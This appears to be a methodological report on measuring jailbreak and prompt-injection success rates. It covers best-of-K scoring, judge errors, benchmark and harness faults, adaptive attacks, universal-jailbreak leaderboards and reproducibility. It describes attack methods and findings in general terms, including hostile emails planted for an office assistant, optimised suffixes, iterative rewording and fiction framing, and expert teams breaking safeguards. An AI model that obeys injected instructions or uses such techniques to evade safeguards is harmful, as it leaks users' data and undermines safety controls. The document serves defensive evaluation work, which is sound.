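The measured success rate also depends on whether the attacker may use a different wording for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for two different measures. Chu and colleagues used it for the share of goals on which at least one wording succeeds, while another paper used it for the success rate of the single best wording across all goals. If nine wordings each succeeded on a different tenth of the goals, the result would be 90% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

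Small changes to an attack can greatly change its success rate. Maple and colleagues cite an attack that disguises requests as code, which succeeded against Claude 2 in 24% of cases when the code was in Python and 74% when it was in Go. The tester should also use only settings that the attacker could choose. For example, a stranger who writes to the office assistant cannot raise its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

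### How many attempts to allow

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Their own method, which only varied the settings for generating text, had a success rate of 89%. GCG, a well-known attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures were not comparable, because Huang and colleagues had given their own method many more attempts. They had generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they had generated only one response per request.

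The formula for a clean sheet gives the size of this advantage. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99^392, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries would score 1% under one-shot scoring and about 98% under best-of-392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the strings from 392 of its 500 optimisation steps. The method that scored 89% may still be the better attack, but the published comparison does not show that it is.

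They also reran the experiment, with 49 responses to each request under each setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the output became more random. This happened because raising the temperature spread the chance of success over more requests. For example, if 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, both rates are 20%. If each of the 100 requests succeeds a fifth of the time instead, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

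The office assistant falls between these extremes. If every task had the same 23% chance, ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.77^10, or 93%, of the tasks. The researcher measured 49%, so many of her tasks must have had a chance close to zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by treating each request's chance as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta curve that matches her two totals predicts about 68% at 100 attempts. (Two totals are just enough to fix the curve and cannot test it, so she would need to measure some larger values of K before relying on that prediction.)

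#### The repeated-sampling baseline

Anyone who reports a best-of-K success rate for an attack should also send the unmodified requests K times. Chu and colleagues tried each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 times per request, but sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

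The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% is probably too high as a measure of harm, because the 160 requests include the doubtful ones on politics and adult content, but those requests were also part of the test in which the jailbreak scored 88%. The models are old, so the figures are no guide to the safety of current ones. They do show that it is an error to credit a jailbreak with successes that may come from asking 50 times.

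Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise at the default temperature in Ollama, a program for running models locally. All three of their judges found that Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to the 50 requests on the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing, though how weak depended mostly on which judge was used.

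The realistic number of attempts depends on the threat model. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can ask a hundred times in private, unless the provider closes the account, but must then recognise which answer is correct. Ten attempts on the office assistant may mean ten hostile emails, and the user might notice one of them.

The number of attempts allowed can also decide which attack looks better. On Vicuna-7B, another small model, Nguyen and colleagues first found that an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in fiction, by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per goal, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The new rules also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment or claim statistical significance.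 A curve of success against the number of attempts would be more informative than either pair of figures.

### How often the judge is wrong

Two studies can agree on the criterion, the goals and the number of attempts and still produce misleading rates because of the judge's mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of the responses and failures make up the remaining 1 − a, so

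expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally unsafe, with a = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system, the judge's TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. On the other, a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 give 0.38 + 0.08, or 46%. Readers would see a 14-point difference in safety where none exists. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the error, because it is the same on both systems.

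Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the models' order.

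Best-of-K scoring gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that does very well on single responses can still be useless for best-of-K scoring. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful responses, at random. After 50 attempts per goal, it would report success on about 39.5% of the goals even if every attempt had failed. The same calculation gives 98% after 392 attempts.

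*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges performed close to chance. Best-of-N, an attack that sends many slightly scrambled copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate on one small model. It fell to last place when the study multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed.

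The study's title overstates how bad judges are in general. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The study measured accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from this sample, so a judge that always agreed with the earlier one would score exactly 50%. Souly and colleagues did not filter their responses this way, and they found almost no average bias in the HarmBench classifier, one of the four judges that later did so badly. Still, the filtered sample is a fair test for best-of-K scoring, which searches for responses that a judge will flag.

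#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A tester who has people label a sample of responses can estimate TPR and FPR and then solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both systems above, this gives 0.30/0.60, which recovers the true 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a bias-corrected estimate with confidence intervals. It also shows that the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough.

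The formula is unreliable when the judge is close to guessing, because TPR and FPR are then nearly equal and dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. The labels must also come from responses like those in the test, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which proposes a new kind of judge, partly does this by listing each judge's false positives and false negatives separately. Multiplying by precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, is simpler but corrects only for false positives, because nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had marked safe.

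Collecting several flagged responses for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, makes it more likely that at least one is a real success. Adding more judges helps less, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

### How to combine the results

An overall success rate depends on how much weight each type of task gets. The researcher's 23% weights the four types equally because she wrote 50 tasks of each. If summarising mail made up 70% of the assistant's real work and the other three types 10% each, the same results would give 38%. An average over several attacks also depends on what it includes. Nguyen and colleagues' keyword search gave a mean of 68.3% over eight attacks, but 62.1% with the unmodified requests included as a ninth row.

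Researchers must also choose how to report results across an attack's adjustable settings. Maple and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Across nine settings on Mistral-7B, its best success rate was 69% and its average was 39.7%, while 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one setting. Researchers comparing a new attack with PAIR could truthfully report any of these as PAIR's success rate, and their choice might determine whether the new attack looks better. The 88% figure is the most useful to a defender who expects attackers to try everything, but it draws on several attempts per request, so it is not comparable to a rate based on one attempt per request.

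### How much could be chance

With 200 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval around the researcher's 23% runs from 17.7% to 29.3%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, prefers the Wilson interval because the usual textbook formula performs poorly near 0% and 100%. For example, the assistant failed on 2 of the 50 web-page tasks, or 4%. The textbook formula gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate cannot be negative, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%.

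The best-of-10 figure took 2,000 runs to produce, but it still rests on 200 tasks, because extra attempts do not add new tasks. To learn how much the figure varies from one test to the next, she would have to repeat the whole procedure, including any search for a good attack. When she compares two versions of the assistant, she should use the same tasks for both and keep the result of each task, so that she can see which results changed.

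These intervals account only for sampling error. A thousand more tasks would narrow the interval around 23%, but would not correct a judge that misses half the leaks or make the tasks resemble real attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore worry more about validity than about sampling error.

### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues do not expect red teaming to meet these standards when its purpose is to find new kinds of failure rather than measure them. Anyone who publishes a rate for comparison should explain how they produced it, since readers can rarely correct for a mismatch in methods afterwards unless the tester logged the results in great detail.

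Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum details that another researcher would need. The table below is a shorter version for the office assistant, with some further invented details.

| Item | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Private information from the mailbox reaches the stranger's address |
| Goals | 200 tasks written by the researcher, 50 of each of four types; not a sample of real use or real attacks |
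| Attacker's conditions | A stranger who can plant text in material the assistant reads, but cannot open the mailbox or change any settings; one fixed wording, developed on 20 other tasks |
| System | The commercial product with default settings, tested over three days in March; the vendor does not disclose the model version |
| Attempts per goal | One, and best of ten; a fresh session each time, with no changes between attempts |
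| Baseline | The same tasks without the hostile instruction, ten attempts each: 0 of 200 |
| Judge | A program that searches outgoing mail for marked passages from the mailbox |
| Judge's errors | The researcher read every flagged message and found no false positives; in 100 unflagged runs she found two leaks in paraphrase, which the program had missed |
| Aggregation | Share of tasks with at least one success; all tasks count equally |
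| Result, one attempt | 46 of 200, or 23% (95% Wilson interval 17.7% to 29.3%) |
| Result, best of ten | 98 of 200, or 49% (95% Wilson interval 42.2% to 55.9%) |
| Not measured | Other wordings, attackers who adapt to the assistant's replies, and how often such attacks happen |

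## Choosing between fixed benchmarks, adaptive attacks and human red teams

The researcher tested the office assistant with one fixed wording of her hostile instruction. If the vendor trains the assistant to ignore that wording, her success rate could fall to zero while an attacker who words the instruction differently could still get the correspondence. She could instead have used a program to search for wordings that work, studied the vendor's filter and written emails to get past it, brought in specialists to attack the assistant, or offered the public a prize for successful attacks.

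| Format | How it would work for the office assistant | What it is good at catching | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | Send the same list of requests to every version | Known attacks that still work; versions that have got worse | Writing the list (reruns are cheap) |
| Agent test environment | Plant hostile emails in a simulated mailbox and watch what the assistant does | Harmful actions, as well as harmful answers | Building and debugging the simulation |
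| Automated search | Let a program generate and try thousands of variants | Combinations that nobody thought to list | Computing time |
| Adaptive attack | Design emails to get past the vendor's particular filter | Defences that stop only the attacks their designers had in mind | Skilled work on each defence |
| Expert red team | Give specialists access for days or weeks | Long attacks that need judgement at each step | Specialists' time |
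| Public competition | Pay strangers for emails that work | Unusual ideas | Prizes, and checking the entries |

The formats overlap in practice. For example, a person or a program can carry out an adaptive attack, and a fixed benchmark may contain the best entries from an old competition.

### Fixed sets of prompts

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, came out in 2023, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench followed in 2024. All three gave researchers a common list of requests for comparing attacks. HarmBench also supplied a judge and ready-made versions of known attacks, and JailbreakBench added a public archive of jailbreaks. Researchers were still using parts of AdvBench in 2026, and newer studies still use HarmBench's requests and software.

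Fixed benchmarks are simple to run. The tester sends every request to the model, and a judge scores the answers. A developer can cheaply repeat the test on each new version and notice if a safeguard has stopped working.

A model may score well only because it refuses a lot. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, therefore pairs its harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a risk score of only 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74 and refused only 0.5% of them.

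MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tries to separate the effect of a jailbreak from a model's ordinary behaviour. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark graded each system's baseline safety, then applied publicly known jailbreaks and reported the difference as a "Resilience Gap". A small gap is reassuring only if the baseline was good, because a model that already answers most harmful requests can hardly get worse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports results by system, attack category and hazard.

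Fixed benchmarks tend to make defences look stronger than they are. Items from public benchmarks can easily end up in the data that developers use to train a model or tune a filter. Many of the attacks are also old, and became well known because they worked on earlier models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a system overfitted to known examples is still partly useful in most of machine learning, but in security an attacker will deliberately look for something the examples left out. They found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

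A fixed test can also stop being informative because every new model passes it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known prompt injections in material from connected services, where a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.998. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next generation, both scored 1.000, so this test cannot show whether Sol is more resistant than its predecessor. On a similar test with stronger attacks, Sol scored 0.910. In August 2026 OpenAI added an evaluation against GPT-Red, a model it trains to discover new attacks.

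Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but this changes what the score means. OpenAI built its current benchmarks for forbidden content around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Keeping the items private, as Scale AI does with part of Fortress, makes it harder to train on them. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are any good. (The secrecy is incomplete anyway, because a company that hosts a model receives every prompt that a tester sends to it.)

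### Agent test environments

An AI office assistant can do harm without writing anything harmful, so a list of prompts is a poor test of it. AgentDojo (2024) tests agents, which are models that can use software tools to take actions. It gives them simulated email, banking, travel and workspace accounts, with hostile instructions in some of the material they read. It reports how often the attacker's goal succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, so a defence that blocks attacks by preventing all work will show a low task completion rate.

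The simulation itself can go wrong. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an unnamed benchmark of this kind and found four faults in its harness, the software that sets up each task, runs the agent and scores the result.

The most basic fault was that most of the attacks never reached the agent. The harness inserted a hostile instruction only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. The field did not match in 39 of the 43 attacks, but the harness still ran those tasks and counted them as trials.

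The scoring was also wrong. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to answer a client, and a hidden instruction tells it to email a stranger. A program that checks only whether the assistant sent an email will count the reply to the client as a successful attack. Shaw scored the records of 258 attack runs in two ways. Checking only which tool the agent used gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent had done with the tool gave 1.2%.

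The other two faults made the results harder to interpret. Some harmless tasks referred to files that did not exist, and when the agent failed for that reason, the harness recorded that a defence had wrongly blocked it. It did so even in runs with no defence, which should have prompted a check. The harness also saved only percentages, so nobody could discover any of this from the results.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a reported attack success rate of 62.8% under the old harness. Under Shaw's corrected version, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. With so few attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. Shaw used only fixed attacks and does not claim that the model is safe.

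Harness faults can also make a system look safer than it is, because an attack cannot succeed if it never reaches the system. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could not use its tools in any of ten trivial tasks, so a low attack success rate would not have been evidence that it resisted prompt injection.

Shaw is an independent researcher whose preprint covers a single benchmark, and it is unclear how common these faults are elsewhere. They are fairly easy to check for, though. A tester can run the harness on two dummy agents: one that obeys every instruction it reads, which should give an attack success rate close to 100%, and one that obeys only the user, which should give a rate of zero. Reading a few complete logs would have revealed the missing instructions.

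### Why a defence needs an attack of its own

Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works. Machine-learning researchers came to the same view through work on altered inputs known as adversarial examples. Conferences kept publishing defences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences gave a false sense of security because they only disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow. An attacker could still find the dangerous inputs in another way. Tramèr and others broke more defences in 2020. By then it was well established that a test of a defence is convincing only if someone has designed the attack with that defence in mind.

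Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. They usually test a new defence on a fixed set of old attacks, or run a generic search program against it with a small budget. A generic program was often enough for image classifiers, because a short program could break most defences better than any person could. Search works less well on text. GCG makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short string, and skilled people still routinely outperform such programs.

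Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences of four kinds: special instructions to the model, extra training on examples of attacks, separate filters that look for attacks, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed from four kinds, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

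Some of the comparisons ran fixed and adaptive attacks in the same test environment. For two defences based on special instructions, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% with an adaptive search. For a model with extra training, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

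Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. Against one defence that relied on a secret, a search with no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues supplied full details of how it worked, the rate rose to 95%. The search therefore achieved most of its success without that knowledge.

These results show that the defences can fail, but not what resources an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Their search program also received a filter's confidence score after each attempt against it, which a stranger sending hostile emails would not normally see. They used different tests for different defences, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

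They recommend that anyone proposing a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand, then release it in a form that other people can easily attack. If a serious attempt fails, how much reassurance that gives depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

### Automated search on a public leaderboard

FAR.AI, the non-profit research group that Gleave leads, launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's figures on universal jailbreaks come from this ranking. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how it works. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They rewrote most of the techniques because they expected companies to have blocked exact copies of well-known prompts already. (This is one more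 reason why a fixed list of published prompts flatters a defence.)

Timm and colleagues tested each model with 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If an attack succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they ran it on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one field.

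| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

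On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, so general experience of what tends to work made a large difference. But the model and field combinations that were weakest against random attacks were mostly also the weakest against expert ones.

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues treat them as a measure of relative difficulty, not a market price. The costs also vary by field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost for Grok in cyber at only $24. For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the figure is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much searching FAR.AI did.

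The three-quarters threshold is stricter than it sounds. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts as successes, far too few to push a useless attack over the threshold, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack that always worked would score only about 76%, so the totals for Grok and Gemini may well be too low.

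The two zeros are reassuring, but FAR.AI calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. If the sample was representative, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

The comparison between models is stronger evidence than any individual figure. The test settings differed slightly, but Timm and colleagues first screened the two robust models at a lower level of reasoning, which should have made them easier to break. Errors by the judge also can't explain a gap as large as hundreds against zero. The test is weaker evidence about harm, because nobody checked whether the models' dangerous answers were correct.

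### When an expert team breaks a model with a clean score

In its system card of 9 July 2026, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and they seemed to leave the model as capable as before. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following week and found no universal jailbreaks, in the cyber field or any other.

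Both results can be correct, because the two organisations ran very different tests. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and sent them as chat messages, with at most a scripted follow-up. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the model's responses, because running them thousands of times would cost too much. UK AISI's testers could adjust their approach after each failure, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds.

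UK AISI's testers also had information that real attackers would not have. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback from its automated filters. An outsider would probably need longer than a few hours, but outsiders can take months, and there may be many of them.

Timing may also explain part of the difference. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A few days after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves mentioned that researchers had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has repeated the tests while changing one condition at a time, so it is impossible to tell which difference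 mattered most.

The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in it, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

A company choosing a model can use the leaderboard to learn which models are vulnerable to low-effort, publicly known techniques. It needs the expert result to judge what a skilled and determined attacker could do. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the low-effort techniques much better than Grok 4.5 but still failed against a skilled attacker.

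More automated search would not necessarily have closed the gap. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. UK AISI still found others. Four private red teams also tested the safeguards over more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

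An expert team's result is hard to turn into a score because it depends on who the experts were, how long they worked and what they could see, and another team would not find the same flaws. One possible measure is time to first success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies reports that the experts eventually broke every system they tested, but that the time needed on some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over about six months. This measure shows progress that the success rate, which stayed at 100%, does not. The models' general ability was only weakly related to their resistance, and Davies attributes the resistance to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

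### Public competitions

A competition uses a crowd instead of a few specialists. Nasr and colleagues ran one online with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. In a selected set of comparable cases, the participants succeeded every time, and the search program 69% of the time.

The participants' 100% is a collective result, though, because it counts a case as broken if any participant broke it. This is best-of-K scoring with a very large K, and an average participant may have done worse than the program. The raw totals, 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another, are also hard to compare because they depend on how many people tried each defence and for how long. They also depend on the prizes, since entrants have little reason to work on flaws that earn nothing.

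Competitions are most useful as a source of ideas for attacks. Organisers can turn the winning attacks into a fixed benchmark and run it on new models, but it will gradually become outdated, as other fixed benchmarks do.

### How the instructions change what testers find

Red team organisers have to tell members what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what would count as harmful, while others defined harm category by category.

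To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises for human testers and rewrote each to cover three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to write 100 attacks, refined them with PAIR, and tried them on five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
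|---|---|
| Included examples | 21.7%, against 14.4% without |
| Defined the harm | 15.1%, against 18.7% without |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9% and 19.2% |
| Named the harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1% and 17.3% |

Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. GLM-5.2, the largest of the five open models, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of attacks when the instructions just asked for physical harm, but to only about 5% when the instructions named a narrower danger, apparently because more specific attacks triggered the model's refusals. An organiser who asked only about the most notorious dangers would have thought the model safer than an organiser who left the subject open.

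The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than others. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail. They did not vary examples and definitions separately, so instructions with examples may have worked better because of something else in the original text. They also say that instruction choices account for nearly as much variation as the choice of target model, but much of that comes from the type of harm, which changes what testers ask for and not just how they ask. Their whole statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

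The attackers were all AI models, so human testers might respond differently. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as attacker and as target. If the seven-point difference between instructions with and without examples is roughly right, it could easily exceed the difference between two competing models. The researchers therefore want anyone who publishes an attack success rate to publish the instructions too, or at least describe them.

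### Who pays for the rankings

Organisations that publish rankings may also do business with the companies they rank. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks on subjects including prompt injection and chemical and biological risks. It developed 12 of them with the chip maker NVIDIA and draws on its Arena, a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers who enter its competitions. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for the public ones itself, has full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest.

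Those rules prevent a developer from buying a better score directly, but Gray Swan still has an interest in keeping its customers. Its announcement gives results for only one benchmark and names only the models with the lowest failure rates, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such selectivity is ordinary in a press release and isn't evidence of bias in the tracker.

FAR.AI is in a similar position, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that it tests models before release for many leading developers. It still published results that embarrassed two large companies, after giving the developers a chance to correct factual errors. OpenAI has an even more obvious interest in what its own system card reports, so its account of UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 is more believable than a claim that UK AISI had failed.

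Readers can judge a ranking better if they can see the data behind it. Gray Swan releases its results under a Creative Commons licence. FAR.AI publishes its method and totals but leaves out details that could help attackers. It shares the full version on request with governments, leading developers and established security researchers.

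## Making a result reproducible

The office assistant's vendor now has a report that hostile emails extract private correspondence in 23% of tasks. Before paying for a fix, the vendor can check that figure by recomputing the rate from the researcher's saved outputs, rerunning her 200 tasks on the assistant, or trying to replicate the effect with new emails, new tasks or another model.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that the field uses "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, follow the US National Academies, which call a study reproducible if an independent team gets consistent results from the same data, code and computing environment, and replicable if new data or different methods confirm the finding. Recomputing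 and rerunning both count as reproducibility, but separating them is helpful with language models because recomputing needs no access to the model.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | If the hosted model changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | All saved outputs, the judge and the scoring code | Wrong arithmetic, bad scoring rules, a poor judge | Still possible |
| Rerun | The same tasks, attack, settings, code and model version | Whether the figure was a fluke or depended on something nobody recorded | Impossible, unless someone kept a copy of the model |
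| Replicate | A clear account of the attack and of what counts as success, plus new prompts or models | Whether the effect extends beyond the original test | Still possible, but a failure says little about the original claim |

Recomputing a result from saved records can be enough to overturn it. Shaw corrected an attack success rate from 21.7% to 1.2% this way, without running any model again. But saved records cannot replace tests that never took place, so Shaw needed new runs to find out how an agent would respond to the attacks the faulty harness had never delivered.

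Saved outputs also let researchers compare judges. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two judges must score the same saved responses, because otherwise a difference in their scores may come from the responses. Their own study is a little weak on this point. The paper says that all three judges worked from one set of responses, but the thesis behind it does not fully specify which responses each judge received.

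A rerun will rarely give exactly the same rate, because the assistant's behaviour varies between runs. If nothing has changed, two runs of the researcher's 200 tasks should normally give rates within about eight percentage points of each other, so a rerun at 18% would be consistent with her 23%.

A rerun can also repeat a mistake. Olszewski and colleagues warn that faulty code will produce the same faulty claim for whoever runs it next. The benchmark that Shaw audited had reported that Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, could not use tools at all. Its tasks referred to files that did not exist, so a rerun would probably have given the same result. When Shaw gave the model ten trivial tasks in a newly built environment, it used its tools correctly in all ten.

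Replication is the only one of these checks that can support a general claim about an attack, but a single attempt is not conclusive. Olszewski and colleagues note that neither success nor failure proves whether the original result was true. For example, if a researcher reports in March that a hostile email worked on the assistant, and the assistant ignores it in June, the researcher may have been wrong or the vendor may have fixed the flaw since.

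### What to record

The researcher should start keeping records before her first test, since she cannot recover most of these details later.

| Record | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date of each run, and how she reached the model (website, app or API) | Nobody can tell whether a different rate on a rerun comes from a different model |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | A rerun may test a better or worse protected product |
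| Tools, their permissions and the contents of the test mailbox | The attack may fail only because the assistant cannot send mail in the new set-up |
| Sampling settings, including temperature, maximum length and any random seed | The outputs may vary more or less than before, which particularly affects best-of-K rates |
| Every attempt, including failures and crashes | Nobody can recompute the rate or see how many attempts came before a screenshot |
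| The judge's exact version, instructions and threshold | A different score may come from a different judge |
| Code, with the versions of the software it depends on | Others must rebuild the test from a prose description and guess at the rest |
| Cost in model calls, money and working hours | Nobody can plan a rerun on the same budget or estimate whether an attacker could afford the attack |

The vendor does not disclose the assistant's model version or system prompt, so the researcher can only record the dates, the product and its visible settings, and say what she could not find out. She could also repeat some of her first day's tasks on the last day to check whether the assistant had changed. She may have good reasons not to publish the hostile emails, but she still needs to save them.

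Shaw's replacement harness does much of this automatically. For every run, it stores the model, the defence, the time, the code and package versions, and a digital fingerprint of the test set, which reveals any later change to the tasks. For every task, it stores each tool call with its inputs and result, the agent's final output, and the condition that defines a successful attack. A reader with those files could rescore the attacks without asking Shaw anything. For now, outsiders have only the harness, because Shaw is withholding the full attack set and the individual results until the final version of the paper is public.

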